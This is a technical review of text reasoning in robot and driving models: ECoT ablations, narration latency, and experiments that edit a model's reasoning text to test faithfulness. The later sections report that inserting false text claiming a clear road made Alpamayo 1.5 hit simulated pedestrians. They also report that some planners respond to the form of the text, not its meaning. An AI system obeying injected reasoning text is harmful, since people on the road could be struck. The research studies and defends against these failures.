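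SimLingo can also produce a path without a commentary, because its training included examples without one. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of writing the commentary. Renz and colleagues report that they have not seen a statistically significant improvement from producing the commentary before the path, although the finished model uses that order by default. They suspect that an improvement would require more suitable data and training methods.

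Poor labels do not obviously explain the null result. The training commentary, which includes what object the simulated car was following and why it swerved, comes from the program that drove the car, so it is closer to the real cause than a reconstruction from video. But that program follows fairly simple rules, which the model may be able to learn from the images and paths without the commentary.

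### Why text helps robot arms

The results for robot arms look much better. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ECoT and compared it with OpenVLA, then the strongest open model, after training both on the same robot data. With a familiar camera position, OpenVLA completed 44% of tasks and ECoT completed 66%. With an unfamiliar position, OpenVLA completed 30% and ECoT 64%. Each model made 314 attempts, and the tasks included unseen objects and instructions such as "put the edible object in the bowl". These models are no longer current, but the result led many groups to add text to robot models.

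ECoT both learned from text and wrote it, so its advantage could have come from either. Some of the same researchers took up this question in Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. They considered three explanations:

- **Better representations.** To write down where the mushroom is, the model has to learn to find it, and whatever it computes to do so is then available for choosing the movement.
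- **An easier way to learn.** With the text in view, the model can first learn the simple step from "move left" to a leftward movement, and only later the hard step from the image to the movement.
- **More computation.** Every extra token gives the model more processing before it acts, whatever the token means.

The researchers designed training methods to test each explanation separately. To test the explanation about representations, they pre-trained a model to write reasoning and then trained it only on actions. In a variant called co-training, the model learned both at the same time but from separate examples. In reasoning dropout, the reasoning came before the action, as in ECoT, but they left it out of some examples so the model also learned to act without it.

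To test whether reasoning makes the task easier to learn, the researchers showed the model the reasoning during training without teaching it to write any, a method they call scaffolding. To test whether reasoning helps by giving the model more computation, they replaced it with up to 300 empty tokens, both in training and when the model acted.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The simulation results are averages over the standard version of LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks, and two versions with moved or added objects. The real tasks used a robot arm.

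| Method | Text when acting | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | None | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Full ECoT | Reasoning | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| Pre-training on reasoning | None | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3 | not tested |
| Co-training | None | 69.3 | not tested |
| Empty tokens | Empty tokens | 63.4 to 63.9 | not tested |

In the simulation, training on text explains almost all of the benefit. The dropout model gained 9.0 points without generating text, compared with 9.2 for full ECoT, and turning its text on did not improve it further. Each simulated figure comes from 13,500 attempts and has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which covers chance variation between attempts but not variation from retraining the same model.

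Scaffolding added only 2.9 points. It differs from dropout only in that the dropout model also has to learn to produce the text, so learning to write the reasoning seems to matter more than having it in context. Chen and colleagues suggest that co-training did poorly because the model learned its two tasks separately, with little overlap between the parts of the model that write and the parts that act.

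The empty tokens made the model worse by nearly 4 points, which is evidence against the computation explanation but does not rule it out. Real text allows a longer chain of calculation because every written word can depend on the words before it, whereas a model can process empty tokens all at once. The simulated model was also small, at about a billion parameters.

On the real arm, the silent models kept less of the benefit. Pre-training preserved 70% of ECoT's gain over the model without text, and dropout only 37%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks are uniform enough for a model to memorise the reasoning for each, while the real-world data are too varied for that.

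### Training on text for a silent model

Two papers from 2026 describe models designed to learn from text but act without it. In the larger project, *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and other institutions annotated nearly 980,000 recorded robot movements (about 2,600 hours) with text and trained a model called ERVLA on them. ERVLA learns to write reasoning, with dropout, but normally predicts its movements directly.

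Removing the text from ERVLA's training while keeping the rest of the method lowered its success rate from 86.9% to 70.8% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the camera, lighting, layout or wording of familiar tasks. On VLABench, a harder test with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the rate fell from 53.2% to 40.9%. ERVLA acts without writing, so these drops show the effect of training on text. Both are much larger than ERVLA's 1.4-point lead on LIBERO-Plus over π0.5, a strong competing model with a different design. The text was therefore important to ERVLA's method, but other methods can reach almost the same score.

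The robot model in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) never writes anything. Its training data consist of 500 recordings of a person adjusting a bottle. For each phase of the movement, such as gripping or rotating, the language model Gemini wrote a sentence about its physical cause. A text encoder turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During training, an extra loss pulled the robot model's internal representation of each movement towards the numbers for the matching phase. The researchers then discarded the component that computes this loss, so the finished model has the same size and speed as the original.

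With the same recordings, adding reasoning raised the success rate on the bottle task in simulation from 79% to 90%. On two tasks absent from the recordings, the rate rose from 45% to 54% for shaking a bottle and from 20% to 26% for moving a can to a pot. Each figure comes from 100 attempts. The gain on the first task is about twice its standard error, but the gains on the new tasks are at most slightly larger than theirs, so the evidence that the benefit transfers is weak.

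How well the text matched the movement was important. A single summary of the reasoning for the whole movement gave 85% success on the bottle task and no benefit on the new tasks. When Li and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the plain task instruction, success fell to 58%, far below the model with no text. An uninformative extra training signal can evidently do considerable harm.

Li and colleagues also tried more familiar ways of using the reasoning. The model succeeded in 71% of attempts when it received the text as an additional input and in 74% when it had to learn to predict the words, compared with 79% without reasoning. The difference between 74% and 79% is within chance. These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models improved by learning to write. The type of model may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues started from a language model that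 could already produce sentences, while Li and colleagues trained a network that generates movements and had no such ability.

### The case for writing while acting

Training on text could in principle teach a model everything it needs for familiar tasks, but nobody can train it on every situation. If a robot is told to fetch something it has never handled, writing down which object is meant and where it lies might guide its movement in a way that its training alone can't. Some theory supports this. Chen and colleagues note that a transformer of fixed size can't solve certain problems, such as long arithmetic, in one pass, but can if it writes intermediate steps. They caution that robot tasks depend more on common sense than on such calculation.

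Their real-arm experiment is the best test of the idea. They report that the dropout model did better with its text switched on than off, and in their examples the writing condition is full ECoT. If so, writing raised success from 60.4% to 77.5%. With standard errors of 4.6 and 4.0 points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Without text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. ECoT writes down the object positions and the next movement, which is the information needed to avoid both mistakes.

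Full ECoT's advantage over the better of the two silent models is less certain. The pre-trained model succeeded in 69.4% of its attempts, 8 points below full ECoT, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. The percentages for individual tasks imply that each model made 111 attempts, with 86 successes for full ECoT and 77 for the pre-trained model.

Two tasks account for this gap of nine successes. In one, the arm had to put something on an unusually high target, and ECoT succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts compared with 4 for the pre-trained model. In the other, the arm had to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, and ECoT succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts compared with 0. On the other tasks, each model succeeded in 73 of 90 attempts. Narration could plausibly help with both tasks, since one requires an unusual movement and the other requires identifying an object, but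 such patterns are easy to find after the fact in a small experiment.

The writing model, ECoT, did not always do better with new objects. The pre-trained model put a watermelon on a towel in 5 of 6 attempts, and ECoT did so in 4. The pre-trained model also moved a mushroom or a carrot to the correct side of the other in all 8 attempts, and ECoT did so in 6. Chen and colleagues point out that the training data contain many instructions with "left" and "right", so the silent models may not have needed to work out the relation in words.

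The other common argument for narration is that it helps on long tasks by recording progress, which might stop the robot from repeating or skipping a step. In an example from Zawalski and colleagues, the model writes that the arm is already holding the carrot and should now take it to the red bowl. ERVLA's results suggest that training on text brings much of this benefit even when the model writes nothing while acting. Training on text raised its success rate on the long tasks in LIBERO-Plus from 62.0% to 82.1%, a slightly larger gain than on the shorter tasks.

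In tests of long tasks on real robots, ERVLA completed 38% without writing, π0.5 completed 35%, and ECoT, which writes before every movement, completed 6%. This is not a fair test of writing because ECoT is an older model and completed only 60% of the basic tasks, while ERVLA completed 96%. The main experiments don't compare ERVLA with its text switched on and off, so they don't show whether writing would have raised its 38% completion rate.

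On current evidence, writing at run time seems worthwhile mainly when a robot faces an unfamiliar object or movement and has time to write. Chen and colleagues recommend full ECoT for the highest success rate, and one of the silent methods when full ECoT would be too slow.

### When text makes performance worse

Even in ECoT's original tests, text did not help in every case. From the familiar camera position, OpenVLA put a mushroom in a tall cup in 80% of attempts and ECoT did so in 30%. From the unfamiliar position, ECoT succeeded in 30% and OpenVLA in 20%, so the first result may partly reflect the small number of attempts.

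A mistake in the text can also lead to a mistake in the movement. Zawalski and colleagues describe an attempt in which the model labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and the arm then reached for the hammer. A model without text could also confuse the two, but writing the wrong label first may commit the model to it. Zawalski and colleagues also tried a version of ECoT on simulator images that look different from its training data. Its reasoning contained more errors than on real images, and it did no better overall than OpenVLA.

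The content of the text also matters. ERVLA's developers added one type of text at a time to a model that writes before acting, and measured success on VLABench, where the model without text scored 19.0%. Text about the goal, the plan, the current sub-task or the reasons for it lowered success by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. A description of the next movement raised it by 4.1 points, and the future path of the gripper, written as image coordinates, raised it by 4.8. All the types together raised it by 8.2. These comparisons don't separate the effect of training on the text from the effect of writing it before acting, but they suggest that a robot gains little from text that explains the task without specifying a movement.

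The original ECoT tests only partly agree. A version that wrote only plans and sub-tasks reached 48% from the familiar camera position, compared with 44% without text, and 48% from the unfamiliar position, compared with 30%. Plans may therefore be more useful when the scene looks unfamiliar.

Inaccurate training text does more damage. In *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, the researchers pre-trained the model on real-robot recordings in which software had marked the position of every object. The marks jumped between nearly identical images, and training on them lowered performance by 6.1 points. With reasoning dropout, the drop was only 1.0 point, probably because the model relied less on the faulty marks.

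The researchers also pre-trained a model that writes text before it acts. With one annotated collection of robot recordings, most of its scores rose slightly, but with four, every score was 1.6 to 3.6 points lower than with no pre-training. They attribute the drop to errors in the text, which carry over into the movements that follow. But each collection added both recordings and text, so this comparison can't separate their effects. ERVLA, which acts without writing text, improved steadily as they added more annotated data, so the recordings probably did not cause the drop. However, ERVLA also generates its movements by a different method, which may have protected it as much as acting without text did.

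## How much time narration takes

When a vision-language-action model writes before it acts, the action has to wait for the last word. A language model has to run its whole network again for every token it writes, whereas it can read all the tokens of its input at once. The delay before an action is therefore roughly:

delay = fixed time + (number of tokens × time per token)

The fixed time covers encoding the images, reading the input and computing the path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA reports timings for its own model on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a workstation graphics card. The model takes 3.4 milliseconds to encode the images, 16.5 to read the input, including the encoded images, and 8.8 to compute the path, or about 29 milliseconds in all. Writing 40 tokens at 1.75 milliseconds each adds 70 milliseconds, which brings the total to 99.

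Writing the path itself as text would be slower still. When NVIDIA had the model write its path as 127 tokens, the path alone took 222 milliseconds, compared with 8.8 milliseconds when the separate action expert produced it.

### Delays on different hardware

NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, so one more token would take the model past it. The paper doesn't state which size of model NVIDIA timed, and its models range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. To write a token, a model has to read nearly all of its parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would have to read 14 gigabytes in 1.75 milliseconds. That is several times faster than a card of this kind can read memory, so NVIDIA probably timed one of the smaller models.

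Outside researchers measured a much longer delay in Alpamayo 1, the openly released version of R1. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed each of the model's modules on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI work. The model took about 4 seconds to produce one path. It wrote 10.12 tokens a second in sentences of 11 to 20 tokens, so the text took between 1.1 and 2.0 of those seconds. Without any text, the model would still have needed two or three seconds.

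The two measurements of writing speed differ by a factor of 56, presumably because the hardware and model sizes differ. A reported delay therefore means little without the hardware and model size.

Robot models show the same pattern. *RoboInter* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The version that wrote nothing took 0.13 seconds per prediction, while the one that wrote 64 tokens took 2.22 seconds, or about 33 milliseconds more for each token. ECoT writes far more before every movement and is slower still. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured ECoT at 5.0 seconds per step in simulation and 5.6 seconds on a real arm.

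| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens written | Delay without text | Delay with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | Not stated | 40 | 0.03 s | 0.10 s |
| Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | About 10 billion | 11 to 20 | 2 to 3 s (calculated) | About 4 s |
| RoboInter | A800 in the real-arm tests | 3 billion | 64 | 0.13 s | 2.2 s |
| ECoT | RTX 4090 | 7 billion | Hundreds | Not measured | 5.0 to 5.6 s |

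Li and colleagues also measured how much the delay improved accuracy. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its movements matched recorded ones. A model with no training on text scored 0.309. An equally fast model that started from a backbone trained on descriptions of robot scenes scored 0.322. The model that wrote 64 tokens scored 0.334. About half of the improvement came without any extra delay, and the other half required two more seconds per prediction.

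### What a delay costs a car and a robot arm

At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 metres in one second. By NVIDIA's figures, it would travel 0.4 metres before a model without text responds and 1.4 metres before a model that writes 40 tokens does, so writing the text adds about a metre. On the DGX Spark, the car would travel 56 metres before the path was ready, 15 to 27 of them while the model was writing. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres on a dry road, so even the shortest of these sentences would add about as much distance as the braking itself.

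The car can keep following its previous path during the delay, because each Alpamayo path covers 6.4 seconds. But that path doesn't account for a pedestrian who has stepped out since it was planned. If the model finishes each run before starting the next, and a pedestrian appears just after the cameras capture an image, the car can't respond until the next run is finished. The response can then take almost twice the delay, or 0.2 seconds on the workstation card and nearly 8 seconds on the Spark.

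A robot arm at a table can hold still during a delay. The cup it is reaching for will usually be in the same place five seconds later, so the delay slows the arm without making it fail. In one run that Duan and colleagues illustrate, the arm takes about 42 steps to put a banana on a plate. That would take almost four minutes at 5.6 seconds per step, or about half a minute at 0.7 seconds, the delay of their fastest version.

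Cutting the delay by almost five seconds had no clear effect on the real arm's success rate. The slow original completed 64% of its tasks and the fastest version 70%, in 180 attempts each, and the difference is little more than its standard error of about 5 points. The delay would matter more if the arm had to catch a moving object or work next to a person.

Simulated tests can completely hide the effect of delay. In the LIBERO household tasks, the scene advances only when the model issues an action, so a model loses nothing by taking five seconds to write. On a road, traffic would have moved during those five seconds.

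### Writing less

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to shorten the sentence. On the DGX Spark, each token takes a tenth of a second, so cutting a sentence from 20 tokens to 10 would save one second out of four. Jeon and colleagues never saw Alpamayo 1 write more than 20 tokens, but its default settings allow up to 256, which would take 25 seconds. They left the limit unchanged because a lower one might harm the model's reasoning, although a system with a fixed deadline would need a lower limit. A limit could also cut off the explanation. If "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" ended after four words, the reader would learn the decision but not its cause.

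Developers can also speed up the model without shortening the text a person can read. Storing the model's parameters with fewer bits reduces the memory it reads for each token. Duan and colleagues did this with ECoT and cut its delay in simulation from 5.0 to 2.2 seconds without lowering its success rate.

When Alpamayo 1 produces six candidate paths, it normally writes a separate sentence for each, and the whole process takes 13.3 seconds. Jeon and colleagues reduced this to 4.1 seconds by having the model generate all six paths from a single sentence and by making the path computation more efficient. The minADE rose from 0.725 to 0.743 metres, and in simulation the car drove slightly further before its first failure (137 metres compared with 132).

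The six paths remained about as varied as before, which suggests that differences between the sentences had added little variety. The drawback is that one sentence now has to explain all six paths, and it can't do that if some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

Most of the wasted time came from encoding the images and reading the input. These steps took more than five times as long for six sentences as for one, because the software repeated both for every path. Writing six sentences side by side took only 1.32 times as long as writing one. A system that read the images once and then wrote six sentences might therefore keep both the speed and the separate explanations.

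A model can also limit its writing to situations that call for it. *Alpamayo-R1* describes AdaThinkDrive, a driving model that learned through reinforcement learning when to reason and when to act directly. NVIDIA, a large supplier, kept the language step in its Alpamayo 2 Edge model, but the model now uses it only when needed.

Writing only at some moments lowers the average delay much more than the longest one. With NVIDIA's timings for R1, a model that wrote at one moment in ten would take 36 milliseconds on average, but still 99 milliseconds whenever it wrote. It would tend to write at difficult moments, when a fast response matters most. The model also has to recognise a difficult moment before it has reasoned about it. On routine stretches, a person reading the output has no current narration and can't tell whether the road is clear or the model has missed something.

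Dropping the text after training removes the delay completely but leaves nothing for a person to read. In Li and colleagues' tests on a real arm, a model that had the trained backbone but wrote nothing did about as well with unfamiliar objects and layouts as the model that wrote, completing 35 of 60 attempts compared with 36. With familiar ones, it did better, with 46 successes compared with 41. Li and colleagues suspect that learning to write and move at the same time interfered with the movements.

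### Reusing old text

Much of the text ECoT generates at each step repeats text from the previous step. Duan and colleagues examined 1,110 recorded robot tasks and found that, on average, only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next. The movement instructions and object positions changed more often.

Fast ECoT divides the text into parts, such as the plan, the sub-task and the object positions, and generates them all at the same time. Normally each part has to wait for the one before it. Fast ECoT instead generates each part using the previous step's versions of the parts before it, so the delay depends on the longest part rather than the total length of all the parts. This more than halved the delay, to 2.2 seconds in simulation and 2.5 seconds on the real arm, without new training.

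Success in simulation rose from 70% to 80%, mostly because success on long tasks rose from 45% to 69%. Speed can't explain this, since the simulated scene waits for the model. Duan and colleagues suggest that building on the previous text makes the model's behaviour more consistent from step to step. On the real arm, success barely changed (64.0% and 63.3%).

With this approach, the model no longer finishes its reasoning for a step before it chooses the movement. It computes the movement from the current image and the previous step's text while it is still writing the new text. A person watching the arm therefore sees the new text and the movement produced at the same time, and an engineer has to look up the earlier text to find which words could have influenced the movement.

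A faster version issues each action as soon as it is ready, using whatever text is already stored, and updates the text in the background. This reduced the delay to about 0.7 seconds. Duan and colleagues tested how much the actions depended on the text by stopping the model after each part of the text, making it act immediately, and measuring how far the action differed from the one it chose after the full text. The background version's actions generally differed less, so the unwritten text would have changed them little.

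Even with no reasoning, the action was already close to the final one in both the original ECoT and the faster versions. Duan and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA, the model ECoT started from, which had learned to act without writing text first. So for many steps in these tests, waiting for the text probably made little difference to the movement.

Reusing old text can also lower success. Duan and colleagues tested a simpler form of reuse, having ECoT rewrite its plan only every fifth step. On the real arm, this cut the time per step by only about a fifth, and success fell from 64% to 48%. Each step took more than four seconds, so the plan could be about 20 seconds out of date. By then the arm could have finished one sub-task and need instructions for the next.

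Li and colleagues reused parts of the text, shortened it, and had their model predict several movements at a time. The model kept parts that change slowly, such as the current sub-task, for 30 control steps, which is more than three seconds at their robot's speed. The delay fell from 2.2 seconds to 0.39. A display of this text would mix new and old information, so it would have to mark the age of each part for a person to know what was current.

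### A slow narrator beside a fast controller

Another solution is to let two models run at their own speeds. One writes text based on the scene, and the other issues actions using the latest text available. Li and colleagues built such a pair from two 3-billion-parameter models. When the acting model waited for the writing model, a prediction took 2.36 seconds. When they ran independently, it took 0.14 seconds, almost as fast as a model that writes nothing. The pair completed 36 of 60 attempts with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the same number as the single model that wrote.

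In the slower test, the writer took about two seconds to produce each text. At that speed, the controller issues about 15 actions before the text is complete. This delay rarely matters in tabletop tasks, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would be 28 metres past the scene described by the time the text was complete.

Reasoning less often also spreads the time it takes over more actions. In one robot system, a 7-billion-parameter language model reasons once for every 75 actions, and a 432-million-parameter network carries them out. On an A100 processor, tasks took 17% longer than with OpenVLA. Reasoning three times as often did not raise the success rate, but reasoning every 100 actions lowered it slightly, perhaps because the system detected its mistakes too late. However, OpenVLA is itself slow. Li and colleagues measured it at 263 milliseconds per action in their own tests, twice as long as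 their fastest models took.

Jeon and colleagues expect cars to use this arrangement too. They argue that a 4-second delay doesn't make Alpamayo useless, because developers often run such models alongside a small, fast driving model. But if the small model steers, the narration describes what the large model would do, which matches the car's next movement only when the two models agree. A monitor that checks the text before the car acts would add more delay.

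### Speaking and acting at the same time

Some robots can talk while they move. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of the same model on a humanoid robot. One copy controls an action while the other listens. The second copy answers questions while the action continues, and interrupts the first if somebody tells the robot to stop.

The robot's movements therefore don't wait for its speech, although it needs enough computing power to run two models. One copy produces the movement and the other answers questions. If a person asks why the robot is reaching to the left, the second copy has to answer from what it can see and has heard, much as a bystander would.

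Even what VITA-E says before an action is only loosely connected to the movement. It outputs a spoken part, such as "Okay, I will put the toy in the box", and an instruction that it doesn't speak. The network that moves the robot uses the model's processing of the unspoken instruction. The training data paired each instruction with a generic confirmation, so the robot could learn to sound cooperative without saying anything specific about its plan.

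*End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) presents ELLSA, a single model that listens, looks, speaks and acts in one-second blocks. If someone speaks to it during an action, it has to answer an ordinary question and carry on, but cancel the action if told to, and it chose correctly in every test. Longer blocks make these choices easier to learn, which may be why ELLSA took its turn in conversation more reliably than speech-only models with blocks as short as 0.16 seconds. Longer blocks probably also slow its reactions, since a command that arrives early in a block may have to wait for the next one.

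These two systems come closest to a person who speaks while driving, but they speak to answer questions. When nobody spoke to ELLSA, the correct behaviour was to act silently. The tests therefore don't measure whether continuous commentary would slow a robot down the way it slowed people who had to watch for hazards while talking.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

A model can also do its intermediate reasoning without words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A sentence such as "first complete subtask 1, then subtask 2" stays the same over many movements, so it provides little guidance for the next one. Their model computes up to two "thoughts", which are lists of numbers, and uses them to produce the next 16 actions. Computing two thoughts should take far less time than generating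 64 tokens.

On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the objects, positions, wording or goals of familiar tasks, the model succeeded in 64% of attempts on average, compared with 58% for π0.5. Most of the improvement came when objects had moved or the goal had changed. The model did worse in both cases when Wu and colleagues removed the thoughts, so the thoughts seem to help.

The thoughts never become text, so a passenger or an operator can't read them, but engineers can plot them. In one test with a robot sorting clothes, the plotted values stayed in one region while people threw irrelevant objects onto the table, and moved to another when the right socks appeared. Such a plot can show that something in the model has changed, but someone has to compare it with the video to work out what.

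Some developers try to make hidden plans translatable into language. Wu and colleagues cite Fast-ThinkAct, a 2026 design whose hidden plans are meant to be "verbalizable". A robot of this type could act at full speed and put its plan into words when asked. Anyone who asked would still have to wait for the words, which might arrive after the action, and trust that they matched the plan. Jeon and colleagues raise a similar objection to ORION and other driving models that compress their reasoning before the planner uses it. They argue that even when these models still produce readable text, it no longer reliably explains the path.

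## Editing the text of driving models to see whether the car follows

Readable text explains a car's path only if the path depends on the text's content. To test this, researchers change the words and see whether the path changes too. Four groups published such tests in 2026, and all four tested the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues call its text "strongly causal", but *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls it "decorative".

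The results conflict less than these verdicts suggest, because the groups compared the text with different things. Editing the text can change Alpamayo 1.5's path, but in most of the tests it changes the path less than blanking the cameras does, and far less than removing the car's record of its own recent motion.

### Replacing the text and nothing else

In a text edit experiment, the model first writes its text and produces a path for a scene. The researchers then replace the text, keep the images and ego history the same, and have the model produce the path again. They also fix the random seed, because otherwise the random noise that Alpamayo's action expert starts from would change the path even if the text stayed the same.

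Manalu and colleagues made five kinds of edit:

- **Deletion** removes the text.
- **Filler** replaces it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- **Rewriting** has a language model change the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right.
- **Negation** uses a fixed template to deny the decision, for example by stating that there is no need to stop.
- **Swapping** inserts a decision that the model wrote for another scene.

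Deletion and filler test whether the model needs any text at all. Rewriting, negation and swapping test whether its path depends on the meaning.

Two controls make the results interpretable. In the first, the researchers re-insert the model's own text, unchanged, through the same software they use for the edits. If the path changes, the procedure itself is disturbing the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Alpamayo models produced exactly the same path and that ORION's path shifted by less than 2 millimetres.

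The second control is a paraphrase. A model may react to any unfamiliar wording, so a changed path doesn't prove that the meaning mattered. Manalu and colleagues therefore also measured how far the path moved when a language model reworded the text without changing its meaning, and subtracted that distance:

effect of meaning = change after the edit − change after a paraphrase

In an invented example, replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right" moves the path 0.9 metres, while replacing it with the paraphrase "move slightly left" moves it 0.3 metres. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6 metres for the effect of meaning. If the paraphrase accidentally alters the decision, the subtraction underestimates this effect.

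The measure also doesn't capture the direction of the change. A path that moves 0.6 metres after the edit may have shifted to the right, matching the new text, or may only have become shorter.

### Models that react to text but not to its meaning

The table gives the average results from Manalu and colleagues, in metres. Each figure for a text edit is how much further the edit moved the path than a paraphrase did. The last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras instead. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, both collections of real drives.

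| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swapping | Negation | Rewriting | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
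| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

The paths planned by AutoVLA and ORION changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it stated a different decision. On DriveLM, removing AutoVLA's text moved its path 45 centimetres, but swapping or negating the text moved it only 1 or 2 centimetres. Rewriting the text had a larger effect than swapping or negating it, so its meaning had some effect. ORION's path changed no more when a rewrite reversed the decision than when a paraphrase kept it.

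AutoVLA's result is surprising because its design lets the words influence every movement. Training evidently did not make the model depend on the decision stated in those words.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION in CARLA, the simulator that produced its training data. On an empty road, they inserted a text that ORION had written just before braking in an earlier run. The text described a clear road and recommended keeping the current speed, but inserting it shortened the predicted path over the next three seconds by an average of 0.43 metres. Because the text did not call for braking, the shorter path is weak evidence that ORION follows what the words say.

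They then shuffled the words at random. The shuffled text shortened the path by 0.42 metres, almost exactly as much as the original. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's texts on this route, shortened the path by 0.82 metres. Orders to stop for a pedestrian, an animal or a red light made the path about 0.2 metres longer and, in closed-loop runs, raised the average speed from 6.5 to about 8.2 metres per second.

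ORION's planner therefore responds to patterns in the text, including its length, that have little to do with its meaning. A deletion test alone would have suggested that ORION uses its reasoning.

### How Alpamayo responds to a changed decision

Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did, but each of the three edits that changed the decision moved the path by about half a metre or more. The largest effect, from rewriting, was 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. At the end of the path, the average difference was 2.1 metres.

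Manalu and colleagues consider this a weak link between text and action. Blanked cameras are a demanding comparison, however, because without images the model can't see where the road goes. A car that fully obeyed an instruction to nudge right instead of left might move only a metre or two, much less than a car that can't see, so the 19.5% is not a score for obedience out of 100. The average could also come from modest changes in every scene or large ones in a few.

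On an empty city street in CARLA, Nguyen and colleagues inserted the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds fell by 0.35 metres. A similar sentence about a stationary car reduced it by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate increased it by 0.08 metres. All three effects were in the direction the text called for, and they recurred on a suburban route.

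These are small changes. If the 0.39 metres came from steady braking, the deceleration would be about 0.2 metres per second squared, and a car travelling at 8 metres per second would need 40 seconds to stop.

The effect was much larger when the simulated car followed the edited predictions. With the sentence about the stationary car inserted at every step, the simulated car was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. Each prediction started from a car that was already slower, so the small changes accumulated. The instruction to accelerate had no clear effect in these runs.

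The older R1 model responded less. The sentences about a pedestrian and a stationary car shortened its planned distance by only 4 and 7 centimetres. In the tests on real images, rewriting moved R1's path by 0.48 metres, but swapping and negation moved it by 0.1 metres or less.

Both groups say the downloadable R1 weights lack the reinforcement learning described in NVIDIA's R1 paper, which included a reward for agreement between text and path. Testing these weights therefore doesn't test the finished model in that paper. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but they say 1.5 also differs from R1 in other ways.

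### When the text is wrong

A model that follows its text will also follow false text. To test how far Alpamayo 1.5 would do this, Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of it in the simulator and continuously inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. With its own text, the model stopped every time. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect.

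They conclude that text can override the images when an obstacle looks small but not when it dominates the view. The contrast between pedestrians and cars supports this, but the difference between four collisions and three does not, because it depends on a single trial.

In their view, these results show a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Text that influences the driving helps to explain it, but a mistake in that text can cause an accident, whereas text with no influence is harmless when wrong but worthless as an explanation. The strict definition of faithfulness from Foutter and colleagues is the extreme case of the first option. If somebody overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", a perfectly faithful model has to turn right regardless of what the images show, even if there is a wall on the right.

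The danger also applies to text that the model writes without researchers' edits. In 17% to 19% of cases with a pedestrian in the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned something that wasn't there or wrongly described what was. CARLA's images look unlike the model's training data, so it may make fewer such mistakes on real roads.

ORION is a poor example of robustness, although Nguyen and colleagues use it as one. When given false statements about pedestrians, it sped up instead of braking. When they filled each of its answers with 150 repetitions of "depicts", its average speed fell to 3.5 metres per second, about half the normal speed. A planner that ignores the meaning of text can still react badly to its form.

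They suggest either catching false statements before they reach the path generator or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical decisions. For example, a designer could let text slow the car but never cancel braking. This would have protected the pedestrians in the simulator, but it would not have helped on the suburban route where Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck because of imaginary speed bumps and animals.

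### Text compared with the car's other inputs

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, compared the effect of the text with that of every other input to Alpamayo 1.5. Using 120 clips of real driving, they changed one input at a time and measured how far the average of six predicted paths moved along the road, which reflects speed and braking, and across it, which reflects steering.

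Removing the ego history changed the planned movement along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the text had the smallest effect of any change tested. The pattern was similar in 120 clips that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, showing scenes such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, where the ego history mattered about 12 times as much as the cameras. For steering, the gap between the cameras and the ego history was much smaller.

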